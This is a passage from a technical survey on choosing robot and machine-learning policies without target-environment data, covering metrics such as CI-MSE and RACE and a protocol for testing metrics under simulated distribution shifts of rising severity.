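The main hardware test used eight checkpoints from three training runs. The task was to turn a block to one target orientation after another, and the researchers counted successful rotations over 20 episodes per policy. The metric's rank correlation with the average number of rotations works out at 0.81, compared with 0.48 for preferring the policy that had trained longer. However, most of the agreement came from identifying the early checkpoints. In one run, the metric correctly predicted that performance would fall as training continued, but the measured drop, from 3.15 rotations to 2.55, could easily be due to chance (p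 = 0.43). The paper doesn't compare the metric with return in the simulator.

In a second test, on five older policies all trained with SAC, the rank correlation was 0.80. Even so, choosing by this metric would have selected the policy with the lowest error, which averaged 17.3 rotations, 13.4 fewer than the best policy's 30.7.

The candidate policy never chooses an action during scoring, which limits what the metric can detect. Two policies trained on similar simulator data would have similar dynamics models and similar scores, even if one handled the block much better. Several of the paper's other results also compare conditions rather than policies. In one experiment, the metric tracked performance almost perfectly across nine versions of the simulator. In another, it correctly ordered eight trials of a single policy on real hands in different states of repair. These results are good evidence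 that the metric measures how hard a target is for a given training setup, but choosing among seeds is a separate problem.

### Comparing policies with expert demonstrations

If someone has demonstrated the task in the target environment, researchers can score a candidate policy by comparing its predicted actions with the demonstrator's. This is common for policies that learn by imitation. The usual measure, mean squared error, gives every moment equal weight, even though errors matter more at some moments than at others. For example, a robot can carry a bottle along many paths, but it has to grip the neck precisely.

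Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, restrict the comparison to moments when precision matters. An AI agent watches each demonstration and marks the intervals that involve contact, fine alignment or other difficult movements. Within these intervals, the metric (CI-MSE) compares the policy's predicted sequence of actions $\hat a$ with the expert's sequence $a$:

$$\ell = \min_{P}\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,q)\in P}\lVert \hat a_p - a_q\rVert^2$$

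Here $P$ matches predicted actions to expert actions a few steps earlier or later, so a correct movement with slightly different timing gets only a small penalty. The metric also smooths the predicted actions the same way the robot does during use. The final score is the median of $\ell$ over all critical moments.

Huang and colleagues tested CI-MSE on 27 policies in a simulator with 49 tasks. The policies differed in network design, amount of training data, length of training and other settings. CI-MSE had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for plain error. More negative values are better here, because low error should go with high success. Choosing by CI-MSE gave the best policy, while choosing by plain error gave one with a success rate 42.5 percentage points lower.

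The largest difference appeared among five policies trained on different amounts of data. Plain error had a correlation of +0.90, so it ranked them almost backwards, while CI-MSE had a correlation of −0.70.

Some of the overall advantage may come from tuning, because the main test used the smoothing and timing settings that gave the highest correlation on those same 27 policies. Even without smoothing or timing adjustments, though, restricting plain error to the critical intervals strengthened its correlation from −0.61 to −0.78.

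The researchers also tested three distribution shifts, each time using demonstrations from the shifted setting.

| Shift | Correlation, plain error | Correlation, CI-MSE | Regret, plain error | Regret, CI-MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects outside the area used in training | −0.77 | −0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| New background and table texture | −0.68 | −0.66 | 12.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Tasks absent from training | −0.36 | −0.69 | 12.0 points | 12.0 points |

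CI-MSE roughly matched or beat plain error on every measure. It ranked policies better on unfamiliar tasks, but this did not lead to a better choice of policy. Many of the policies almost never succeeded under the last two shifts, which made them hard to rank by any method.

Huang and colleagues ran eight comparisons on a real robot arm, each with four policies and unfamiliar objects or surroundings. CI-MSE ordered all four policies correctly in four comparisons, and plain error did so in one, but the two metrics had the same regret in six of the eight. CI-MSE was less reliable on the two tasks where different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations. In one of these comparisons, both metrics had a correlation of +0.40, when it should have been negative. A policy can score badly just because its movement style differs from the demonstrator's.

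### RACE

Kim and colleagues account for differences in style by estimating how much a run can vary and still succeed. They also address a second weakness of average error. If a policy would drop a cup halfway through a task, the recording still continues with the cup in the robot's hand, so the policy may get full marks for later steps it would never have reached.

RACE scores a policy on a successful recorded run as follows:

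1. At each observation, compare the policy's predicted actions with the recorded ones, separately for each group of movements, such as the position and rotation of each arm. The deviation $\delta$ in a group is the average of the largest half of the differences.
2. Find recorded observations that resemble this one, and measure how much the recorded actions differ from each other there. A chosen quantile of these differences becomes the threshold $\eta$.
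3. Give the group a score of $w = \exp(-\max(\delta/\eta - 1,\, 0))$. Deviations within the threshold get 1, and larger ones get less.
4. Combine the scores of the $G$ groups into one score for the step, giving more influence to the lowest:

$$p_t = -\log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} e^{-w_{t,g}}\right)$$

5. Multiply the step scores together as the run proceeds, and average the running product over the run's $T$ steps:

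$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{u=1}^{t} p_u$$

The policy's overall score is the average of $S$ over all the recorded runs.

For example, in a five-step run with one group of movements, a deviation of 1.5 times the threshold gives that step a score of $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61. If this happens at the third step and every other deviation is within the threshold, the running product is 1, 1, 0.61, 0.61, 0.61, and the average is 0.76. The same mistake at the last step gives an average of 0.92. Early mistakes lower the average more because they reduce the credit for every later step.

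The running product assumes that a policy does not recover from a large error, so a policy that does recover still loses credit for the rest of the run. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that variation among successful runs can't show whether a particular policy would recover.

Their experiment covered eight simulated two-handed tasks, with 200 trials per checkpoint. They computed every metric with three sets of recordings, each containing ten successful runs. The first set came from the same source as the training demonstrations. The second came from a separately trained policy, which passed through somewhat different states. For the third, they added random noise to that policy's actions and kept runs that still succeeded.

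The table gives the average rank correlation with success. The signs are reversed for the three error measures, so a positive number is always good.

| Recorded runs | RACE | Off-manifold norm | Training loss on the runs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out demonstrations | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| Runs of another policy | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Runs of another policy with noise | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.47 | 0.30 |

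RACE barely changed, while the training loss went from moderately useful to misleading. With the noisy runs, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss gave an average normalized regret of 0.61, compared with 0.08 for RACE. One possible explanation is that later checkpoints fit the demonstrations more tightly and so disagree more with any other way of doing the task. Mean squared error was also unreliable, with a slightly negative correlation on the first two sets but a positive one on the noisiest.

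The paper's text says the off-manifold norm's correlation also turned negative, but its average stayed positive on all three sets. It was negative for some individual tasks, such as −0.41 for making coffee with the noisy runs. In the detailed results for runs of another policy, RACE has identical figures to three decimal places on the can-sorting and drawer tasks. One set was probably copied from the other, so the averages for that row may be slightly off.

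The shift in this experiment affected only the recordings. Each checkpoint's success was measured in the environment it had trained for. The results show that RACE tolerates imperfect recordings, which is valuable because clean demonstrations are hard to obtain, but not that it can pick the policy that will cope best with a changed environment.

A smaller experiment helps explain why RACE does better. It added noise to the actions of a box-packing policy, either lightly throughout the run or strongly while the robot aligned the lid with the box. The two versions had almost the same mean squared error, but success fell by 4 percentage points with the light noise and by 40 points with the concentrated noise. RACE fell by 1.4% and 53%. In separate tests on four of the tasks, replacing the running product with a simple average lowered the rank correlation from 0.76 to 0.63, while removing the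 threshold had a larger effect, lowering it to 0.31.

RACE's main results use settings tuned for each task. With one set of settings for all tasks, its average correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.69. A team with no success rates to tune on should expect a correlation closer to 0.69, which is still higher than any other metric's average.

It is less clear how much information RACE adds beyond each checkpoint's training time. Success often rises during training, so a metric could do well simply by ranking later checkpoints higher. Kim and colleagues compare RACE with three other metrics, but not with taking the last checkpoint.

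*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) checks for this kind of problem in two ways. First, it simulates 5,000 sets of results in which a checkpoint's chance of success depends only on its training budget, to estimate how large a correlation the budget alone would produce. Second, it compares only checkpoints with the same budget, to test whether the metric identifies which seed did better. Kim and colleagues could run the second check by comparing their seeds at the same point in training.

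### Logged successes and failures

Records that include failures can be used to test whether a candidate can tell good actions from bad ones. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* proposed a way to do this in 2019 for tasks that either succeed or fail. An action counts as effective if success is still possible afterwards, and catastrophic otherwise. Suppose a policy that has made no catastrophic mistake so far makes one at the next step with probability $\epsilon$, on average over the $T$ steps of an episode. Its success rate is then at least $1 - T\epsilon$. With 20 steps and a 1% chance of a mistake at each, the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time.

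The difficulty is that a failed run does not reveal which action ruined it. A successful run is more informative because all of its actions must have been effective. The method therefore uses the candidate's critic $Q$, which estimates the future reward of each action, and compares the steps of successful runs with all recorded steps:

$$\mathrm{OPC}(Q) = p\,\Pr(Q > b \mid \text{successful run}) - \Pr(Q > b)$$

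Here $p$, which the method sets to 1, is the share of actions that would be effective under an ideal policy. The threshold $b$ is the value that gives that candidate its highest score. If the critic's value is above the threshold for 90% of the steps in successful runs but only 60% of all steps, the score is 0.30. The SoftOPC variant uses the average value of $Q$ instead of a threshold.

The most demanding test used 15 grasping models trained in simulation and then run on a real robot using camera images. The paper reports that its scores reliably predicted the relative performance of such policies. The theory requires deterministic tasks and a policy that always takes the action its critic scores highest.

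Leibovich and colleagues later found that the method did worse than their own score in all 225 comparisons. They gave it 2,940 real trials, all run by the candidates it had to rank, which should have been a large advantage. But their policies used a separate network to choose actions, so the critic's estimates may have been a poor guide to what each policy would do. Neither result shows which method would be better on another task.

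More general methods estimate return from logged rewards, but they have their own settings, and choosing these without trials in the target environment is another selection problem. LSTD-Tournament, a 2025 method, addresses this problem by comparing several candidate estimates of a policy's future reward and selecting the one that best fits the logged data.

### A few labels or trials

Even a few target results can be more useful than a large amount of unlabelled data. The clearest recent evidence comes from image classification. *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write programs that train a classifier from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. It combined these with human-designed programs to form a set of 16,977 candidates, divided into 35 selection problems.

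Metrics that used no labels were unreliable. On one data set, three measures of how well images cluster chose nearly the best program from one group of candidates, with a regret of 0 to 3 percentage points depending on the number of training labels, but their regret on other groups was 15 and 39 points. Metrics based on internal representations also gave the same score to programs that shared a frozen network, however differently they used it. The encoder metrics for robot policies had the same limitation.

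Selection methods that used at most 25 labels had much lower regret than the unsupervised metrics. Labelling images at random worked very well, and had the lowest average regret on the programs designed by people. More elaborate ways of choosing images sometimes needed fewer labels but could be unstable. On one problem, two of them found the best program with fewer than 25 labels, but after 40 labels they switched to one that was 30% less accurate.

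Labels used for selection are not available for training. Lin and colleagues tested this trade-off by using half of a fixed set of labels to choose the program. Final accuracy rose by 19 to 26 points on a set of eye scans, but it fell on four of the six data sets with every selection method they tried, because selection with the unsupervised metrics was already good enough.

These results don't carry over directly to robot trials. One labelled image can test every classifier, but one robot trial tests only the policy that controls the robot, so 25 trials would leave at least 35 of Leibovich and colleagues' 60 grasping policies untested.

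Active offline policy selection (Konyushkova et al., 2021) reduces this problem because a trial of one policy also provides some information about others that choose similar actions. This should help most when the candidates fall into a few distinct groups of similar policies. It could mislead when two policies act alike almost everywhere but differ at one critical moment.

### What a team without target data can borrow

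A team with no target data can learn the most from the grasping experiment, where testing every candidate in heavily randomized scenes that it had not trained in was nearly as accurate as the combined score and required no real images. The scenes should be the same for every candidate. Otherwise, a policy trained with mild randomization may look better only because its test was easier.

In the box-packing experiment, light noise throughout a run had little effect on success, but noise during the alignment of the lid caused many failures. This suggests adding a separate disturbance test with noise only in the critical intervals, where small errors matter. A team could mark these intervals in ordinary simulator runs, as CI-MSE does with demonstrations. Nobody seems to have checked whether this ranks policies better for a changed target.

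RACE and CI-MSE themselves are less useful to such a team. When computed on baseline runs, they predict success in the baseline environment, which anyone with a fast simulator can measure directly.

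## Checking a metric as the distribution shift grows

A metric can rank policies well under a small change to the environment and badly under a larger one. A team without target data can check for this by changing the simulator more and more from the baseline, treating each altered version as a stand-in for the target, and seeing whether the metric still ranks the policies well. The team tests the metric against the policies' returns in these altered simulators, so those returns must not influence the metric's design.

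The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the candidate set and the metric, including its settings and whether a high or low value is good. Compute the metric for every candidate in the baseline environment and keep those values from then on.
2. Choose several kinds of shift, such as heavier limbs, noisier sensors and delayed actions, with several levels of each. Run every candidate at every level.
3. At each level, report the rank correlation between the metric and return, and the regret from choosing by the metric. Report both figures for baseline return too.
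4. Resample the policies and repeat the calculation, to see how much the figures depend on which candidates happened to be in the set.
5. Keep some kinds of shift out of all tuning, and test the finished metric on them.

The metric's values must stay fixed across shift levels. If the metric is recomputed in each altered simulator, both the metric and the policies' return will often get worse as the shift grows. The two would then correlate strongly when all levels are pooled, even if the metric could not rank the policies at any single level.

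The rule for which candidates to include also needs to be set in advance. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, the benchmark for classifiers tested on altered images, compared ways of choosing among networks that fit their training data closely, and then among all the networks. The researchers had not set the cut-off for a close fit beforehand. With all the networks included, average normalized regret rose from 0.14 to 0.24 for sharpness, one of the measures, and from 0.18 to 0.30 for accuracy on unaltered validation images.

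Every candidate should face the same starting states and chance events, so that luck largely cancels when one return is subtracted from another. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar protocol, running each trained agent twice with the same random seeds and introducing a shift halfway through one of the runs. In a deterministic simulator, the two runs are identical until the shift, so any later difference comes from it. However, the protocol ranks agents by how much the shift changes their return, not by their return under the shift, which is what matters for selection.

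The usual way to resample is the bootstrap, which randomly draws as many policies as the set contains, with replacement, and recalculates everything for each draw. Using the same draws for the metric and for baseline return gives an interval for the difference between them. If the set contains several checkpoints per training run, each draw should take whole runs, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other, and forty checkpoints from four runs are therefore closer to four independent policies than to forty.

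### Six policies at rising severity

The six invented policies from earlier had similar baseline returns but very different returns under a moderate shift. This table adds a mild and a severe shift of the same kind.

| Policy | Metric | Baseline | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100 | 95 | 60 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 99 | 94 | 82 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 98 | 88 | 35 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 97 | 93 | 78 | 5 |
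| E | 4 | 96 | 91 | 70 | 3 |
| F | 2 | 95 | 86 | 48 | 8 |

The metric's values stay the same throughout, but its agreement with return changes a great deal.

| | Baseline | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst policy | 5 | 9 | 47 | 5 |
| Rank correlation, metric | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.94 | −0.71 |
| Rank correlation, baseline return | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.20 | −0.14 |
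| Regret, metric | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Regret, baseline return | 0 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Expected regret, random pick | 2.5 | 3.8 | 19.8 | 2.5 |

Under the mild shift, there is a ceiling effect: all the policies still do nearly as well as they can. Choosing a policy by the metric loses only 2 points, even though its correlation of 0.54 looks mediocre, because the policies it puts in the wrong order have similar returns.

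Under the severe shift, every policy has almost stopped working, which creates a floor effect. The metric's ranking is closer to backwards than to correct, but this makes little practical difference because the policy it selects scores 5, compared with 8 for the best and 3 for the worst. A graph of correlation against severity would make the reversal look more serious than it is. A team that needs a working robot should deploy none of these policies if it expects a shift this severe.

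Normalized regret makes the severe level look worse than it is. The metric's normalized regret is 0.60 under the severe shift and 0.09 under the moderate shift, even though its raw regret is lower under the severe shift. Reporting the gap between the best and worst policies at each level makes this discrepancy easy to see.

Averaging over shift levels would hide most of this. Ranking the six policies by their average return over the three shifts gives the same order as ranking them by the moderate shift alone, because returns differ most there. Fujimoto and colleagues make a related point with three imaginary agents facing a shift that worsens over time. All three have the same average return, but one stays steady, one declines slowly, and one starts highest and ends lowest.

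Averaging the regret over all 20 possible groups of three from the six policies gives a more stable estimate. The metric's average regret is 1.1 under the mild shift, 0.8 under the moderate one and 2.8 under the severe one. Selecting by baseline return gives 0.7, 14.2 and 1.8. The metric's advantage comes entirely from the moderate shift, the only level at which its regret is lower.

### Floors and near-ties among robot policies

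Similar floors appear in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark that tested 17 robot policies, most of which had learned from demonstrations, on eight tabletop tasks. It applied 22 changes before the robot started and 20 while it was working. Under either of two changes alone, the five policies tested succeeded at least 70% of the time, but under both together they succeeded only 9% to 13% of the time. Ranking the five at that level would mean very little, because a policy that always completed one of the eight tasks and never the others would score 12.5%.

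A shift can make most candidate policies fail while a few still succeed. Under one change to how the robot executes its actions, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded at most 5% of the time, while the other two succeeded 72% and 87% of the time. Correlation would be a poor summary here because it would mostly reflect how the metric ranks policies that fail. Regret would still be informative, since picking any of the 15 would give a success rate more than 80 percentage points below the best policy's.

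The benchmark also illustrates why the performance of baseline return as a selection metric should be reported at every level of shift. Across all 17 policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the published success rates in ordinary conditions have a rank correlation of 0.93 with the average over changes made during a run, and 0.77 with the average over changes made beforehand. Choosing the policy with the highest ordinary success rate would have had no regret in the first case and a regret of 2.5 points in the second. The paper emphasizes, however, that success in ordinary conditions does not guarantee robustness, and gives examples of policies whose rank order reverses.

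Policies with similar ordinary success rates are harder to rank. Among the eight policies with the highest rates, all between 92% and 99%, the two correlations fall to 0.60 and 0.19. A new metric would be most useful for choosing among policies this close together.

### When noise makes the correlation rise

A metric's correlation with return can rise steadily from mild to moderate shift even when the metric is equally good at every level and only the quality of the measured returns changes. The rise alone doesn't show that the metric captures something that matters only under stress.

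Measured returns vary partly because the policies differ and partly because each estimate comes from a limited number of episodes. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from real differences:

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{policies}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{policies}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

If the noise is independent of the metric and of the true returns, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R}$$

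The formula is exact for linear correlation and approximate for rank correlation. A metric whose true correlation is 0.8 at every level of shift will have an observed correlation of 0.44 where reliability is 0.3, and 0.76 where it is 0.9. Reliability is low under a mild shift because the policies differ little. It rises as the shift grows and the policies' results spread out, then falls again when all the policies fail. A metric of constant quality can therefore seem to improve and then get much worse.

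In the six-policy example, suppose the returns are success percentages from 100 episodes each. Subtracting the expected sampling noise from the observed variance gives a reliability of about 0.37 under the mild shift and 0.94 under the moderate one. Under the mild shift, even a metric perfectly correlated with the true returns would be expected to have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the measured returns. Under the severe shift, the six percentages vary less than would be expected by chance if all the policies were equally good, so the estimated reliability is zero and the correlation of −0.71 could easily be an accident.

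With 1,000 episodes per policy and the same percentages, reliability would be 0.94, 0.99 and 0.85. The reversal at the severe level would then be much harder to attribute to measurement noise, but it would still mean a loss of only 3 points and be based on six policies.

A researcher can run every candidate twice, on separate episodes, and correlate the two sets of returns. That correlation estimates the reliability of one set without assuming a form for the noise. Leibovich and colleagues' repeated hardware trials allow the same kind of check.

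Dividing an observed correlation by $\sqrt{R}$ gives an estimate of the true correlation, but the estimate is unstable when the reliability $R$ is close to zero, and it can exceed 1. In a simulator, it is usually better to run more episodes until reliability is high at every level. Noise in the metric also lowers its correlations, but if the metric's values are frozen, it lowers them by the same proportion at every level and so can't create a trend.

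### Choosing a scale for severity

For a single quantity, such as the weight of a robot's load, the natural scale is its physical unit. Several quantities at once need a rule for combining them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a grid of simulators with the ordinary one at the centre. In their tests on Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Ant (a four-legged robot), each row changes the mass of the bodies and each column changes friction, from 0.2 to 1.8 times normal in 11 steps. The radius of a cell is the larger of its row and column distances from the centre. At radius $k$, a policy's score is its worst average return:

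$$W_k(\pi) = \min_{M \in G_k} J(\pi, M)$$

where $G_k$ contains the cells at exactly that radius. At radius 1 these are the eight neighbours of the centre, and at radius 5 they are the 40 cells on the edge of the grid.

On Cartpole, the researchers compared 16 training settings with four seeds each. Twelve had almost the same baseline return, between 496 and 499 in the ordinary simulator, but ranged from 191 to 418 at radius 4. This comes close to the direct test of whether policies with tied baseline returns perform differently under shift, although each figure averages four policies. The setting with the highest baseline return scored 366 at radius 4. At radius 5 it scored 241, while the best of the twelve scored 357.

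Rankings can also stay the same for several steps and then change. Chen, Liu and colleagues trained a four-legged Go2 robot to bound, using ordinary PPO and four versions of their method that differ in how strongly training smooths the critic's estimates of future reward.

| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 11.3 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Smoothing 0.00005 | 13.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
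| Smoothing 0.0001 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Smoothing 0.001 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Smoothing 0.01 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 9.1 |

The rank correlation between baseline return and worst return is 0.90 at radii 1 and 2, but −0.10 at radius 3. A researcher who stopped at radius 2 would have found no regret from choosing by baseline return. At radius 3 the regret is 6.0, because the policy that was best at every smaller radius becomes the worst. This loss matters, unlike the one in the severe column of the six-policy example, because two other policies still score about 9.

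Worst-case scores are biased low, and the bias grows with the radius because the minimum is taken over more cells. The lowest of many noisy averages tends to be below its cell's true value. If all the cells at a radius were equally hard, the score would be about 1.4 standard errors too low with eight cells and 2.2 too low with 40. Using one set of episodes to find the worst cell and another to measure it removes this bias. The Go2 score of 3.1 is the lowest of 24 averages, each from 25 episodes, so it is worth measuring again.

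The radius also depends on the chosen step sizes. In the Go2 grid, three steps in one direction add 4.5 kg to the robot's body, and three in the other multiply friction by 2.5. The two cells have the same radius but may not be equally difficult.

### The shifts in RobustRLlib

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a library that applies shifts from six sources to standard control tasks, with adapters for more advanced robots. Teams can use it instead of building their own altered simulators from scratch.

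| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | Gravity up to 40% stronger or weaker |
| Observations | Noise equal to a tenth of each sensor's usual variation |
| Actions | A disturbance that opposes the command just chosen |
| Timing | Observations that arrive up to 16 milliseconds late |
| Task semantics | A moved goal, or a blurred camera image |
| Reward or cost | Noise added to the reward during training |

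The shifts can be random, fixed, adversarial or changing over time, and users can combine them. Corrupted reward matters only during training. Sensor noise of 0.1 radians can't be compared directly with noise of 0.1 metres per second, and scaling the noise to each sensor's usual variation partly solves this problem.

The main experiment trained 20 algorithms, froze the resulting policies and tested them in 220 altered conditions at four levels of severity. It used five seeds per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition, with the same episodes for every policy. Scores fell both for algorithms designed for robustness and for standard ones, and the robust algorithms' lead shrank from 10.3 points on a normalized scale at the first level to 5.1 at the fourth. The smaller lead could mean that the robust algorithms help less under severe shifts, or that all the scores were approaching a floor. The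 spread of scores at each level would help to tell these explanations apart.

The four levels are only roughly comparable. In one maze task, motors 20% weaker than normal count as level 1 and motors 20% stronger count as level 2. Adversarial actions have no natural measure of distance from normal. Opposing the agent's command is the mildest level in one maze and the most severe in another.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to how much it harms performance. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested a policy that inserts a battery into a computer mouse using camera images. The strongest blur altered the images by 13% and cut the policy's performance to a third of its normal level. Changes in brightness altered the same images seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

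An alternative is to set shift levels by how much they reduce the candidates' average return. In the six-policy example, the mild, moderate and severe shifts leave the average candidate with 94%, 64% and 6% of its baseline return. Using similar percentages for every kind of shift would make the kinds easier to compare and show in advance where ceilings and floors are likely. This method uses shifted returns only to set the levels, not to rank the policies. The levels would need recalculating for each new candidate set, so physical units should appear beside them.

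### Measures tested on altered photographs

The most thorough recent test of this kind, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, covers nearly 13,000 training runs of three small image-classifier designs, with different learning rates, batch sizes, seeds and other settings. The researchers calculated 40 measures for each network from ordinary images alone, then tested the networks on one collection of corrupted images and one of image sequences with gradual perturbations.

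Most measures behaved differently on corrupted images, and the difference depended on the network design. The table gives average Kendall correlations among networks that differ in one training setting. A positive correlation means that the measure is higher for networks with a larger gap, as intended. The ordinary gap is the difference between training and test accuracy. The corruption loss is the further accuracy lost when the test images are corrupted.

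| Measure | NiN, ordinary gap | NiN, corruption loss | ResNet, ordinary gap | ResNet, corruption loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.19 | −0.16 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Sharpness (how much weight changes raise the loss) | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Input-gradient norm (how strongly small image changes affect the loss) | −0.12 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Sharpness was a useful metric for ResNet on ordinary images but did not predict the same networks' loss on corrupted images. The reverse held for NiN, so validating sharpness on ordinary images would have been misleading for both architectures. Among NiN networks, many measures ranked those with different learning rates no better than chance, although they did better when only the penalty on large weights varied.

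For selection, the benchmark used the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on altered images. Two measures, a scaled version of sharpness and the input-gradient norm, each had an average normalized regret of about 0.13. Choosing by accuracy on ordinary validation images had a regret of 0.18, and the intervals for all three overlap widely. A random choice had a regret of 0.39. Choosing by validation loss had 0.44, so almost any measure could have looked good if loss were the only baseline.

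A network with a small gap can still perform poorly, just as a policy can keep a large share of its return and still perform poorly. These results therefore do not establish which measure would find the most accurate network on altered images.

The researchers also broke down regret by severity for the corrupted images.

| Severity | Sharpness | Validation accuracy | Random choice | Candidate sets |
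|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 4 |

Validation accuracy does as well as sharpness under the mildest corruption and much worse from level 3 onwards, which is the pattern a designer of selection metrics would hope for. But the levels do not all use the same candidate sets, so the change may come from the networks as well as the corruption. Sharpness also stands out partly because it was the best of 40 measures. None of the five best measures at severity 1 was among the five best at severity 2.

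### Measures chosen on one shift and used on another

In a further experiment, the researchers used results from one shifted dataset to choose a metric for the other. For each of ten sets of candidate networks, they found the metric that performed best on the other nine sets under the first shift, then used it to select a network from the remaining set under the second shift.

| How the researchers chose the measure | Regret on perturbed sequences | Regret on corrupted images |
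|---|---|---|
| By results on the other shift | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| By results on ordinary test images | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| By results on the same shift | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| No measure, random network | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Choosing a network with a measure selected on the other shift was clearly better than choosing one at random, but no better than using a measure selected on ordinary images. Selecting the measure on the same shift did not help either, so the change of shift was probably not the main difficulty. With only nine sets to judge 36 measures, the measure that ranked first may have done so largely by luck.

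Transfer was weaker when the goal was to minimize the drop in accuracy from ordinary to altered images. With this goal, the ranking of families of measures for ResNet was negatively correlated between the two shifts, in both directions, though only three of the candidate sets used ResNet.

Both shifts in this experiment were forms of Gaussian noise at the same severity, so it provides little evidence on whether a measure chosen on noise would work for other kinds of shift, such as blur or fog. For reinforcement learning, the held-out kinds should change a different part of the system from the kinds used in tuning. Even a new value of the same property can make a metric fail, as Träuble and colleagues' encoder metrics mostly did when the cube's colour was new to the encoder. RACE's test on varied recordings would not count as a test on a held-out kind of shift, because the robot's environment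 stayed the same.

The timing of a change can matter as much as its type. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, one policy succeeded 6% of the time when the camera moved before the run and 61% when it moved during the run. But when an object's target location changed, success was 57% if the change came before the run and 29% if it came during the run. A thorough test would treat changes before and during a run as separate kinds of shift.

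The kind of shift a method was designed for does not reliably predict where it will work. In the RobustRLlib tests, an algorithm that trains against disturbed observations was also the best under disturbed actions, and one that trains with varied physics was also the best under delays. A designer should therefore test a metric even on kinds of shift that seem unrelated to it, and should not assume it will succeed on those that seem closely related.

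A new metric should also be compared with average return under the tuning shifts, which is a stronger alternative than baseline return. A team that has already run all its candidates under those shifts can choose the one with the highest average without any extra runs, as in an ordinary disturbance test. If the new metric doesn't lead to lower regret than this average on the held-out kinds of shift, it adds nothing to the results the team already has.

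When a metric has been tested on only a few kinds of shift, its performance on other kinds remains uncertain, however many policies were tested. Resampling 200 policies can give a narrow confidence interval for the metric's performance when friction changes, but it provides no information about its performance under delays. Success on two held-out kinds of shift is only two pieces of evidence that the metric will succeed on a third.

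### From simulated shifts to the real target

Numbers measured under simulated shifts do not carry over directly to hardware, so a correlation of 0.94 under a moderate simulated change does not predict 0.94 on a real robot. The comparison with baseline return can carry over, especially if the metric does better under many unrelated kinds of shift. Failure in simulation is more informative than success, because if a metric misranks policies when the simulated arm has slightly more friction, there is little reason to trust it on a real arm with more friction and several other differences.

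A team can often locate its target on the severity scales without measuring returns there. It can weigh the load, time the delay between camera and motor, and record sensor noise while the robot stands still. Chen, Hu and colleagues did this for the battery-inserting policy, marking the real platform's measured value for each of eight kinds of change. The levels near those values should count most in judging a metric. If all the candidates do equally well at those levels, the choice between them hardly matters for that kind of shift, and if their returns are all near the minimum, the team needs better candidates.

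Real target environments usually combine several changes. The library's combined tests, which took their settings from earlier work on transferring policies to real robots, cut the scores of two of its strongest methods to less than half their ordinary level. Each combination lowered scores more than any of its component changes did alone. A protocol that tests only one change at a time could therefore rate the target shift as mild when the policies will be close to failure. Including a few realistic combinations among the held-out shifts guards against this.

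Simulated changes can also differ from real ones in ways that no severity scale captures, as Khor and Weng's random pushes did, and only hardware results can reveal this. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with one version of their method on a real Go2 robot trotting with extra weight. Their version followed the commanded speed more accurately at two of three speeds with 2 kg added, but at only one with 4 kg. In simulation, its lead in return had also disappeared at the largest radius. This agreement is suggestive at best, since the hardware trial involved two policies and measured tracking error instead of return.

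Teams that have deployed robots before may have better evidence in their own records. They can compute the metric for older policies whose real performance they know and check whether it ranks them correctly. Those results come from a real target and require no new robot time. The older policies should resemble the current candidates in design and training, and the team must finalize the metric's settings before anyone looks at how the policies performed.
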